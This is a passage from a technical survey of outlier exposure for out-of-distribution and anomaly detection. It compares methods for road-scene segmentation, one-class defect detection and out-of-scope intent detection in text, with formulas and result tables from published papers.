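| Yes-or-no output for each class, with pasting | 49.1% | 43.4% |

Pasting in anomalies matters far more than the choice between a uniform target and a separate output. The scores for those two options differ by less than the variation between test runs. Networks with yes-or-no outputs detected the most animals but were worst at their normal task.

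The size of the pasted patch also matters. On a validation set of small real obstacles, training with patches covering 5% of the image gave an AUPR of 25.4% and an FPR95 of 90.0%. Varying the size from 0.1% to 10% improved these to 36.9% and 20.0%. Very small obstacles remained difficult, partly because the network predicts at a quarter of the image's resolution.

### Entropy, abstention and density

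*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2020) applies standard OE to pixels. The network is trained toward high entropy, and so toward the uniform target, on pixels of unfamiliar objects. A logistic regression then removes false alarms by predicting, without access to the true labels, whether each flagged region is really an anomaly.

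In the tests by Chan and colleagues, this method reached an AUPR of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0% for plain MSP. On RoadObstacle21, its FPR95 was only 0.8%. But when an obstacle counted as found only if the overlap exceeded 50%, the method missed 177 of 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms.

PEBAL, from 2022, adds an output for abstaining and sets a separate penalty for its use at each pixel. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ that of the extra output, the loss on a familiar pixel is

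$$-\ln\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\Big)$$

where $a$ is larger for pixels with low energy, which look familiar. With $p_y = 0.2$ and $p_{\text{abstain}} = 0.7$, the loss is 0.60 if $a = 2$ and 1.31 if $a = 10$. Abstaining is therefore cheap where the network finds a pixel strange and expensive on ordinary road. PEBAL also trains on pasted objects and pushes their energy up.

DenseHybrid, also from 2022, combines two estimates for each pixel. One is the probability that the pixel is an outlier, learned from pasted objects. The other is how common such a pixel is in the familiar data, which could help detect objects unlike any of the pasted ones.

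### Judging regions instead of pixels

RbA and Mask2Anomaly, both from 2023, build on Mask2Former, a network that divides an image into soft regions, called masks, and classifies each mask as a whole. If mask $i$ covers pixel $z$ to degree $m_i(z)$ and has probability $p_i(k)$ of belonging to class $k$, the pixel's score for that class is $q_k(z) = \sum_i p_i(k)\,m_i(z)$. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses the anomaly score

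$$-\sum_{k=1}^{19} \tanh q_k(z)$$

Suppose a single mask covers a road pixel to a degree of 0.95 and has a 98% probability of being road. The pixel's score is about $-0.73$. If a mask covers a crate to a degree of 0.9 but has only a 10% probability of belonging to any known class, all of it assigned to "road", the score is about $-0.09$. The crate's higher score marks it as more anomalous, because its mask is unlikely to belong to any known class. Since these scores come from whole masks, they have less of the pixel-level noise that causes scattered false alarms.

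Both methods then fine-tune on pasted objects. RbA lowers the known-class scores of the pasted pixels, and Mask2Anomaly uses a contrastive loss that separates the known masks from the pasted ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) collects results on RoadObstacle21 and on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of real street photographs with small obstacles. The table adds two newer methods. PixOOD uses features from a large pretrained image model and does not use outliers. LR takes regions from Segment Anything, a general network for outlining objects, and compares how likely each region is under a model of outliers and under a model of familiar data.

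| Method | Outliers in training | RoadObstacle21, AUPR | RoadObstacle21, FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, mean $F_1$ | LostAndFound, AUPR | LostAndFound, mean $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | no | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% | 30.1% | 10.3% |
| PEBAL | yes | 5.0% | 12.7% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Entropy maximization | yes | 85.1% | 0.8% | 48.5% | 77.9% | 49.9% |
| DenseHybrid | yes | 87.1% | 0.2% | 50.7% | 78.7% | 52.3% |
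| RbA | no | 87.9% | 3.3% | 50.4% | – | – |
| RbA | yes | 95.1% | 0.1% | 57.4% | 79.3% | 59.3% |
| Mask2Anomaly | yes | 93.2% | 0.2% | 68.2% | – | – |
| PixOOD | no | 88.9% | 0.3% | 50.8% | 85.1% | 44.4% |
| LR | yes | 92.0% | 0.2% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 72.6% |

The methods with the best region scores were all trained on outliers, but PEBAL shows that such training does not guarantee a good one. PixOOD, which was trained without outliers, has the highest AUPR on LostAndFound but much weaker region scores. LR has the best region scores on both datasets, yet its FPR95 on LostAndFound is 100%. Segment Anything outlines only the objects it is prompted for, so some obstacles probably never get a region for LR to score.

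These methods use different networks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of outliers. Shoeb and colleagues also compared the same pretrained network with and without entropy maximization. Entropy maximization raised AUPR from 42.7% to 81.5% on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound. Segmentation quality on Cityscapes fell by about two points, which matters because a car encounters pedestrians far more often than fallen crates. UEM, from 2024, avoids this drop by putting the outlier detector in a separate module and leaving the segmentation network unchanged.

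### Learning to detect the pasting

A dog pasted into a road scene can have a hard outline, light from the wrong direction, another camera's noise, and an impossible size or position. A network can lower its outlier loss by detecting any of these flaws, much as a classifier can learn to recognize images from a particular generator.

In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues tested whether their detector was responding to the pasting itself by pasting in familiar objects, which a novelty detector should ignore. When they moved an object within the same photograph, their detector found the pasted pixels with an AUPR of 19.7%, while MSP-based detectors reached at most 7.4%. When they pasted objects from another driving dataset into Cityscapes, the figures were 34.1% and 7.4%. They concluded that their success on pasted animals came partly from recognizing the pasting. On eight photographs with real animals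 on or near the road, their detector's AUPR was only 25.6%, though still well above the best MSP detector's 6.8%.

A test set made by pasting rewards the same shortcut, so it matters how each set was made:

| Test set | Origin of the anomalies |
|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Objects from PASCAL VOC pasted into Cityscapes |
| Fishyscapes Web | Objects from recent web images pasted into Cityscapes |
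| StreetHazards | Computer simulation of the whole scene |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, LostAndFound-NoKnown | Real objects placed on real streets |
| RoadAnomaly, RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 | Real photographs |

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) tried to hide signs of pasting. For the Web set, they smoothed each object's edges, matched its brightness and colors to the background, and added noise. Later versions also had motion blur, blur for distance and a glow like that of overexposed film. The benchmark includes Lost & Found partly to expose methods that detect the pasting instead of the anomalies.

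Bevandić and colleagues' 2021 network reached an AUPR of 86.2% on Static and 21.2% on Lost & Found. Some of this gap must come from the size of the anomalies, which cover about 2.4% of the scored pixels in Static and roughly a tenth of that in Lost & Found. Even so, a good score on Static is weak evidence that a detector will notice real debris. Shoeb and colleagues leave Static out of their survey because its images are made in much the same way as the training outliers.

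### Painting the object into the scene

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, replace pasting with diffusion inpainting, in which an image generator redraws part of a picture. Their pipeline, POC, works as follows:

1. A segmentation model that accepts written prompts finds the road, and POC picks a random area on it.
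2. Stable Diffusion redraws a square around that area from a prompt such as "A good photo of a cat".
3. The segmentation model outlines the new object. If it finds none, POC discards the image.
4. POC blends the object into the original photograph with a softened outline, so that nearby shadows survive but lane markings farther away stay unaltered.

The generator tends to match the scene's lighting and to make a bird smaller than a garbage bin. De Jorge and colleagues fine-tuned three methods on pasted COCO objects and on inpainted objects of the same classes. RPL, the third method, trains a small add-on to a frozen segmentation network. The table shows AUPR on two sets of real images. SMIYC Anomaly is the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan.

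| Method | Fishyscapes Lost & Found: no outliers | Pasted | Inpainted | SMIYC Anomaly: no outliers | Pasted | Inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 36.8% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| RPL | 1.6% | 58.4% | 69.2% | 53.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| RbA | 61.0% | 70.9% | 78.9% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 89.4% |

Inpainting helped all three methods on Lost & Found, which has the same camera setup as Cityscapes, and hurt all three on the web photographs of SMIYC Anomaly. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that realistic objects help less when the scenes look so different from those in Cityscapes. The gains can't all be credited to better edges and lighting, because POC also places objects on the road and gives them more plausible sizes.

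Inpainting leaves traces too, so de Jorge and colleagues also inpainted familiar objects, such as cars and people, into their synthetic test sets. A detector that flags everything synthetic would lose precision on these sets. On inpainted Cityscapes scenes, Mask2Anomaly had an AUPR of 35.4% before fine-tuning, 93.9% after training on pasted objects and 94.7% after training on inpainted ones. The version trained on pasted objects saw no inpainted ones in training, so it must have learned more than the marks of cutting and pasting.

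### Which objects to insert

Shoeb and colleagues point out that methods insert different sets of objects, and that little research examines how this choice affects detection. They worry that networks overfit to the objects seen in training, and current benchmarks contain too few kinds of obstacle to reveal this.

There is some evidence that the choice of outliers matters. One early baseline trained on Cityscapes' own "void" pixels, which belong to none of the 19 classes and need no pasting. With a reject class, this gave an AUPR of only 9.2% on RoadObstacle21, worse than plain MSP. The differences between varied sets of objects seem smaller. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced the 80 COCO classes with 25 objects likely to turn up on a street, AUPR on Lost & Found fell from 73.0% to 68.8% for Mask2Anomaly but rose from 69.2% to 74.2% for RPL. Training on these 25 classes did not always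 give the best results even on synthetic test sets made with the same classes, perhaps because the COCO list is more varied.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses ChatGPT to suggest objects that would be unusual in a street, then uses Stable Diffusion to paint them onto the road or over a known object. The paper trains a detector that draws boxes around objects rather than labeling pixels.

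According to *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), the standard inpainting procedure also often handles small obstacles poorly, and a remedy is to enlarge the area, redraw it and shrink the result. The same paper finds that stronger generators, such as Flux and Qwen Image, are worse at adding objects that don't belong in a scene, so they may not produce better anomalies.

Two other papers look for alternatives to outlier training. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) argues that the success of outlier training depends on how varied and relevant the outliers are, and uses a vision-language model's knowledge instead. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that the extra training makes outlier-training methods less practical for systems that must work in real time or without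 modification.

### Familiar streets in the dark

Covariate shift causes false alarms in road scenes too. De Jorge and colleagues inserted the same 25 kinds of object into three sets of street photographs. When trained on pasted objects, Mask2Anomaly had an AUPR of 93.9% on Cityscapes, 85.5% on Indian roads and 72.8% on a set that includes night scenes. Anomalous pixels got high anomaly scores across their test sets, but familiar pixels also scored higher in unfamiliar conditions, and in one picture the detector flagged the night sky.

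De Jorge and colleagues argue that tests should avoid such shifts, because cars will operate in areas that their training data represent well. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) takes the opposite view and introduces ComsAmy, a benchmark that varies the weather, the scene and the type of anomaly. Tests without a shift are better for measuring whether a detector recognizes new objects. But a car trained on clear German streets may still have to drive at night, where a detector that mistakes the dark for an obstacle would be of little use.

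## One normal class: outlier exposure against one-class training

The road-scene networks had 19 labeled classes, but a screw factory may have only photographs of good screws, which form a single class. Researchers usually call this setting anomaly detection, and they call familiar data normal and unfamiliar inputs anomalies. A softmax over one class always gives 100%, so standard OE cannot lower the confidence.

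When there is only one normal class, researchers can invent classes for the network to predict, such as how far a normal image has been rotated. Training can then push the network's predictions toward uniform on outliers. The more traditional approach is to learn a compact description of the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it.

### A ball around the normal data

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), from 2018, trains a network $\phi$ to place normal inputs near a fixed point $c$ in feature space:

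$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi_\theta(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

The anomaly score is the squared distance from $c$. A network that maps every input to $c$ would have zero loss but detect no anomalies.

Outliers rule out this useless solution. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, add them through the hypersphere classifier (HSC). It puts $c$ at the origin and sets the probability that an input is normal to $e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}$. Cross-entropy then gives one loss for normal inputs and another for outliers:

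$$\ell_{\text{normal}} = \lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{outlier}} = -\ln\big(1 - e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}\big)$$

At a squared distance of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 for a normal input and 2.35 for an outlier. At a squared distance of 3, it is 3 for a normal input and 0.05 for an outlier. Without any outliers, HSC reduces to Deep SVDD. (In the experiments, Ruff and colleagues replaced the squared distance with $\sqrt{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2+1}-1$, which grows more slowly for distant points.)

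An ordinary binary classifier can also separate normal data from outliers, but its last layer draws a flat boundary. Suppose the normal features cluster around the origin of a plane and all the training outliers lie to the right. A flat boundary between them accepts every point on the left, however far away, while a ball around the origin rejects distant points in every direction. This is the usual argument for one-class training. It is weaker for deep networks, because the ball is in feature space and the network may map a new kind of anomaly into it.

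### One class against the rest

Ruff and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 class, such as airplanes, as normal and tested how well a detector separated it from the other nine. They repeated this for every class and averaged the AUROC. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. For ImageNet, they treated each of 30 classes in turn as normal and took training outliers from the ImageNet-22K classes outside ImageNet-1K.

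Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, extended the comparison to other datasets. These are the average AUROC figures:

| Normal data | Deep SVDD, no outliers | HSC | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Bird species | 59.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Textures | 56.8% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
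| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.3% | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The compact boundary made almost no difference, since HSC and the binary classifier scored within a point of each other on every dataset. Deep SVDD is a weak baseline, so the table overstates the benefit of outliers. CSI, the best method without outliers or pretraining, reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on ImageNet. CLIP, which scores images against written labels, reached 98.5% and 99.9% without training on these tasks.

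Training details may explain why researchers had not noticed how well a plain classifier works. In 2019, Hendrycks and other colleagues reported an AUROC of only 56.1% on ImageNet for a similar classifier. Ruff and colleagues got 97.5% with the same kind of loss. They suspect that the earlier classifier's training batches had unequal numbers of normal images and outliers.

### From thousands of outliers to one

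A binary classifier needs surprisingly few outliers to beat earlier methods. In the 2020 experiments on ImageNet, 64 random outliers were enough to beat all of them. By 2022 the result to beat had risen from 85.7% to 91.6%, and beating it took about 256 outliers.

HSC did better than the binary classifier when there were very few outliers. The classifier overtook it at about eight outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet and the bird images. With only one outlier, HSC was already competitive on clothing and digits, while the classifier needed many. Both methods needed more outliers when all classes but one counted as normal, because the normal data were much more varied.

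Liznerski and colleagues also used an evolutionary search to find, for each class, the single outlier that gave the highest AUROC on the test set. These outliers gave an average AUROC of 79.3% with HSC and 75.5% with the binary classifier over ten ImageNet classes, and 77.7% and 69.9% on CIFAR-10. Nobody could choose these images in practice, because the search used the test anomalies. With HSC, the ideal outlier worked about as well as 32 random ones.

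Training with a poorly chosen outlier can be worse than training with none. With the most harmful image the search found, HSC's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.3%, well below that of Deep SVDD without outliers. The binary classifier's AUROC on the ImageNet classes fell to 26.3%, far worse than random guessing. HSC was more robust than the classifier on both datasets, probably because its loss pulls normal images together regardless of the outlier. The most harmful outliers often had similar colors to the normal images.

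### Why random photographs are so informative

Ruff and colleagues suggest that each photograph contains structure at many scales, from fine texture to whole objects, so even one outlier gives the network several examples of what is not normal. To test this, they trained with 64 ImageNet outliers and blurred them by increasing amounts. Detection got worse quickly, even with slight blurring. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because they blurred only the outliers, so the network could have separated the two groups by sharpness and learned little about their content.

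The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of the result. Both the anomalies in the benchmarks and the training outliers are photographs of everyday things, so a network that learns to tell airplanes from random photographs has learned much of what it needs to reject a photograph of a dog.

Defects are a different case, because a scratched screw is still a screw. A network can learn to separate good screws from cats and trucks without learning anything about scratches. Liznerski and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials with real defects. With ImageNet-22K outliers, HSC reached an AUROC of about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, while the best methods reached about 99%. The number of outliers had little effect.

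### Making defects from normal images

MVTec AD has 15 categories, each of them a separate task with between 60 and 391 normal training images. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, make outliers from these images. Their method cuts a rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colors, and pastes it back at a random place. A network $g$ then learns to recognize the altered images:

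$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CE}(g(x), 0) + \text{CE}(g(\text{CP}(x)), 1)\big]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and CP the cut-and-paste step. Another version pastes a long, thin strip that looks more like a scratch. After training, Li and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the network's features for normal images and score a new image by how far its features lie from the center, relative to the spread in each direction.

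| What the network learns to recognize | Average AUROC on MVTec AD |
|---|---|
| Rotations | 73.1% |
| Strips of random color | 85.0% |
| Pasted rectangles | 90.9% |
| Pasted strips | 93.5% |
| Pasted rectangles and strips, as separate classes | 95.2% |

Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised the best result to 96.6%. Rotation prediction works well for telling kinds of object apart, but it does little to train the network to detect small irregularities. The shape of the pasted piece also matters. On carpets, rectangles gave 67.9% and strips 94.6%, while on grids, rectangles gave 99.9% and strips 95.5%.

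Li and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure may explain why the method works. When they plotted the network's features, the pasted images hardly overlapped with real defects, but the real defects were separate from normal images. The network therefore seems to have learned more than what its training outliers look like.

Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *DRÆM*, make synthetic defects from foreign material instead. They use Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern, to cover parts of a normal image with pictures of textures. One network learns to restore the original image, and another uses both the altered image and the restoration to mark the defect. *Unveiling the Anomalies in an Ever-Changing World* (2024) explains that using both images reduces overfitting to the appearance of synthetic defects. Zavrtanik et al. (2022), in *DSR*, argue that the restoring network can still overfit.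 They alter internal features instead of pixels, and report that the network can then also correct deformed objects.

The source of the foreign material may not matter much. *Teacher Encoder-Student Decoder Denoising Guided Segmentation Network for Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses the same textures and cites evidence that ImageNet pictures work about as well. ImageNet pictures were nearly useless as separate outliers on MVTec AD, so placing them inside a normal image seems to make them useful, as it did in road scenes.

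*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still describes MVTec AD as the standard benchmark, but the benchmark no longer separates the best methods well. According to *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (2025), leading methods often differ by less than one percentage point at locating defects. MVTec AD 2 has eight harder scenarios, some with transparent or reflective objects.

*SuperAD* (2025) reports results for two established methods, EfficientAD and PatchCore, on the new dataset. Scores are the average overlap with each defect when the detector flags at most 5% of normal pixels. EfficientAD averaged 58.7% and PatchCore 53.8%, and both fell below 30% on the hardest scenarios. A third method, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its performance under mixed lighting. MVTec, the company behind both datasets, was still judging entries to a challenge on its test server in May 2026. These three methods do not rely on pasted defects,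 so their results do not show how much such defects would help.

### Density models

CutPaste finishes with a density estimate over features. PixelCNN++, the model that rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images, estimates density over pixels. The loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used to correct it compares a familiar image with an outlier:

$$\max\{0,\; N + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

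Here nll is the negative log of an image's probability and $N$ is the number of pixels. If nll is 3.0 bits per pixel for a familiar image and 2.5 for an outlier, the loss is 1.5 bits per pixel. The loss would be zero if the outlier's nll were 4.0 bits per pixel.

This training raised the AUROC on house numbers to 75.8%, but the detector still had to reject 86.9% of familiar images to catch 95% of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 52.4% to 68.5%. The model's average AUROC was 83.7%, against 97.8% for a CIFAR-10 classifier with standard OE, although the classifier had class labels to learn from. A likely reason for the gap is that an image's probability depends heavily on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbors, which has little to do with the object in the image.

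### Known anomalies that hide others

An operator may have a few real anomalies and want to train on them. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) found that this can make a detector worse at catching other kinds of anomalies. The paper compared the share of anomalies caught with and without the extra training, at the same false alarm rate.

One experiment used tops from Fashion-MNIST as the normal data and compared Deep SVDD with Deep SAD, which also pushes known anomalies away from the center. With shirts as the known anomalies, Deep SAD caught many more pullovers than Deep SVDD did, but for classes unlike shirts, such as boots, it did about the same or much worse. With sneakers as the known anomalies, it caught at least about 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and detection of the other classes hardly changed. Training on both shirts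 and sneakers improved detection of most classes but worsened detection of trousers in all three mixtures tested.

The effect was larger in data on misuse of cellular radio spectrum. Training on one kind of misuse raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost zero to over 93%, while detection of two other kinds fell by over 50%.

In these experiments, known anomalies did the most harm when they resembled the normal data. This is consistent with the search for harmful single outliers, which often found images with similar colors. The finding is also a reason for caution with CutPaste, whose defects are close to normal images by design. These defects may work on MVTec AD because many real defects there are also small local irregularities.

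The bias is hard to measure when anomalies are rare. Ye and colleagues prove a bound in which the required number of validation examples grows roughly with $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies. If anomalies are ten times rarer, an operator needs about 100 times as many examples for the same precision.

### Anomalies among the normal data

The training data may also contain anomalies that nobody has noticed. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, try to use these hidden anomalies as outliers. Methods for wild data start from a similar mixture, but they also use a set of labeled familiar examples.

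Latent outlier exposure (LOE) gives every example two opposing losses. For a detector like Deep SVDD, the normal loss $L_n$ is the squared distance from the center, and the anomaly loss $L_a$ is one divided by that distance squared. The total is

$$\sum_{i} (1-y_i)\,L_n(x_i) + y_i\,L_a(x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the method currently treats example $i$ as an anomaly and 0 otherwise. For each batch, LOE ranks the examples by $L_n - L_a$, labels the top share $\alpha$ as anomalies, and updates the network. If $\alpha$ is 10%, a batch of 100 has ten presumed anomalies, and an example's label can change the next time it appears. A soft version sets $y_i$ to 0.5 for presumed anomalies, so both losses count equally. At test time, the score is $L_n$ alone, because new anomalies may differ from those in training.

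Qiu and colleagues tested LOE with a detector called NTL, which learns its own ways of transforming the data. The table shows AUROC when 10% of the training data are anomalies. The first row is calculated from the differences they report.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95.7% | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Contaminated, all treated as normal | 91.3% | 85.0% | 94.2% |
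| Contaminated, suspected anomalies removed | 93.5% | 89.1% | 95.3% |
| LOE | 94.9% | 92.9% | 95.9% |
| Soft LOE | 94.9% | 92.5% | 95.4% |

LOE recovers most of the loss on the first two datasets and about half of it on MVTec AD. The soft version is safer when contamination is heavier. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the hard version reached 59.6%, compared with 76.0% for treating everything as normal and 79.2% for soft LOE. An operator also has to guess $\alpha$, though on CIFAR-10 a guess that was off by five percentage points lowered the hard version's score by at most 1.4 points.

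In the image experiments, the hidden anomalies were of the same kinds as the test anomalies. For MVTec AD, Qiu and colleagues made them by adding noise to the features of test defects. If a factory's hidden defects are all scratches, LOE could get better at finding scratches but worse at finding other defects, as in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

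## Outlier exposure for text classifiers

Most text classifiers have several labeled classes, so standard OE applies to them directly, with sentences from some other source as outliers. Deciding which texts should count as unfamiliar is harder.

Suppose a bank's assistant handles questions about cards and transfers but not mortgages. "Will it rain tomorrow?" is a far case, because its topic and vocabulary have nothing to do with banking. "How do I increase my mortgage?" is a near case, because it differs by one word from "How do I increase my limit?", which the assistant can answer. Researchers call what the user wants the intent. A request outside the known intents is out of scope.

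A text can also differ from the training data only in style. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may still correctly label a complaint about cold soup as negative. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, call this a background shift, the textual counterpart of a covariate shift. On many benchmarks, a detector nevertheless scores higher for rejecting such texts.

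### The first text experiments

In their 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, on three tasks. They then fine-tuned the networks, using sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as outliers. They tested the networks on outliers from ten other sources, including image captions, restaurant reviews, emails and weblogs. They measured FPR90, the share of familiar texts that a detector rejects when it catches 90% of the outliers.

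| Familiar text | FPR90, MSP alone | FPR90, with outlier exposure | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, with outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics) | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (50 types of question) | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (positive and negative film reviews) | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are as large as those on images, but most of the tests used inputs very different from the training data. A TREC classifier can reject a caption or a restaurant review by learning to recognize questions, without learning to distinguish familiar types of question from unfamiliar ones. None of the tests held out a newsgroup topic or a type of question.

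The SST results are harder to interpret because one of the unfamiliar sources, IMDB, also consists of film reviews. Before outlier exposure, the AUROC on IMDB was 54.3%, close to guessing. That counts as a failure in this test, but a sentiment classifier ought to be confident about film reviews from another website. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 85.9%, so the network learned to doubt texts that it could probably have classified. (The IMDB figures come from a detailed table that seems to use a second run, with books from Project Gutenberg as outliers. That run had an average AUROC of 90.1%, so the change of source made little difference.)

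Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the method to language models, which predict the next word or character instead of a class. They trained the models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and scored new passages by the average bits needed to encode each word or character. On WikiText-2 passages, the outlier loss pushed the model toward giving every word in its vocabulary the same probability. FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for the word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character-level model, which stayed at 100% on weblogs.

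The word-level result is impressive for a detector, but the training deliberately ruins the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. This is acceptable if the model only has to recognize one kind of text. It would not suit a general-purpose language model, which has to write sensible sentences even when the right reply is "I don't know".

### Formatting as a shortcut

Text from two sources can differ in capitalization, punctuation, length and leftover markup. If the familiar text is in lowercase and the outliers are not, one capital letter is enough to tell them apart. A network that relies on this cue will accept any unfamiliar text in lowercase.

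This is why Hendrycks and colleagues edited their outliers. For the classifiers, they split the Wikipedia articles into sentences and removed the low-quality ones. For the character-level language model, they converted the outliers to lowercase and removed every character that does not occur in Penn Treebank. They give no figures for unedited outliers, so it is unclear how much the editing helped.

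Editing removes only the differences that someone has thought of. Wikipedia sentences still sound like an encyclopedia after editing, and a network trained on customers' questions can learn to reject that tone.

### What pretrained transformers changed

The networks of 2018 had little knowledge of language before they learned their tasks. BERT and similar transformers first learn to fill in missing words in a huge amount of text, then train on a task. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found that these models detect unfamiliar text better than earlier networks, many of which often did worse than chance. Larger models were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining data could improve robustness.

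Pretraining therefore provides some of what outlier exposure was meant to add. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) trained BERT on four datasets, holding out some classes to use as novel inputs at test time. The average AUROC was 71.1% without outliers. Standard outlier exposure with Wikipedia text raised it to 74.6%, a much smaller gain than in 2018.

The two experiments differ in more than pretraining, since the held-out classes were close to the training data and most of the 2018 test sets were far from it. BERT also had plenty of room for improvement. When Xu and colleagues used real examples of the held-out classes as outliers, standard OE reached 96.7%. This is not a fair test of novelty detection, because the model had already seen those classes in training, but it shows that the loss still works on a pretrained model. The problem was the Wikipedia text,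 which is a poor substitute for examples of a missing class.

### Out-of-scope intents

CLINC150, a common benchmark for this problem, has 22,500 queries covering 150 intents in ten domains, and another 1,200 queries that fit none of those intents. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made the test harder by treating only a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents as known. At test time, they treated queries from the remaining intents as unfamiliar, along with the out-of-scope queries.

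The network is BERT with a reject class, trained on two kinds of outlier. The easy ones are general sentences from collections of questions, film reviews and business reviews. The hard ones are mixtures of two familiar queries with different intents. Averaging the words of two sentences makes no sense, so the method takes a randomly weighted average of their feature vectors, much as BootOOD does with image features. A mixture of "freeze my card" and "send money abroad" lies somewhere between the two intents, as a request for an unsupported service might. Each batch has about four mixtures for every familiar query and every general sentence.

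The table gives the $F_1$ score for detecting unfamiliar queries. The first column of scores is for an ordinary classifier with a separate outlier detector fitted to its features.

| Share of intents known | No outliers | General sentences | Mixtures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 83.0% | 36.9% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 84.2% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 83.1% | 48.3% | 80.4% | 86.3% |

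Zhan and colleagues conclude that the mixtures matter much more than the general sentences. The table probably exaggerates the difference, because their method has no threshold and rejects a query only if the reject class has the highest probability. A network trained on general sentences alone might rank unfamiliar queries fairly well but seldom give the reject class the highest probability. AUROC would have distinguished this from poor ranking, because it measures ranking without depending on a threshold.

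The scores in the first row are also less impressive than they look, because about 80% of the test queries are unfamiliar when only a quarter of the intents are known. A system that rejected every query would have an $F_1$ of about 89%. The combined method scores higher and also labels known queries well, with an overall accuracy of 88.4%. The mixtures alone score no higher than such a system, and with three quarters of the intents known they do worse than the classifier trained without outliers.

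The two kinds of outlier seem to complement each other. A mixture always lies between familiar queries, so mixtures cannot prepare the network for a question about the weather. The source of the general sentences mattered little, as using banking queries or programming questions instead changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. On a banking dataset, accuracy dropped when there were 5,000 mixtures for every 100 familiar queries, and Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fell inside known intents. Virtual outliers for images have the same weakness.

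*DROID* (2025) also combines mixtures with general sentences, and found that about 500 of each per pass over the data gave the most stable results.

### Masking the words that give the class away

Kim and colleagues make outliers by removing words from familiar sentences. Their method, Pseudo Outlier Exposure, uses a trained transformer's attention scores, which indicate how strongly each word influences the vector that summarizes the sentence. It replaces the most influential words with a blank, one at a time, and measures the distance from the summary vector to the nearest class. Once the vector is farther from that class than any of the class's training examples, the method keeps the sentence as an outlier.

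Blanking out words might turn "Please freeze my debit card" into "Please ___ my debit ___". The result has the same style and length as a real query, so the network cannot use formatting to tell them apart. During training, the method fills the blanks with random words so that the network does not learn to detect blanks. It then pulls sentences of the same class together in feature space, treating the damaged sentences as one more class.

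However, a request for a new service, such as "How do I increase my mortgage?", is fluent and has a clear intent, unlike the damaged sentences used as outliers. A network could therefore learn to reject incoherent text and still accept the mortgage question.

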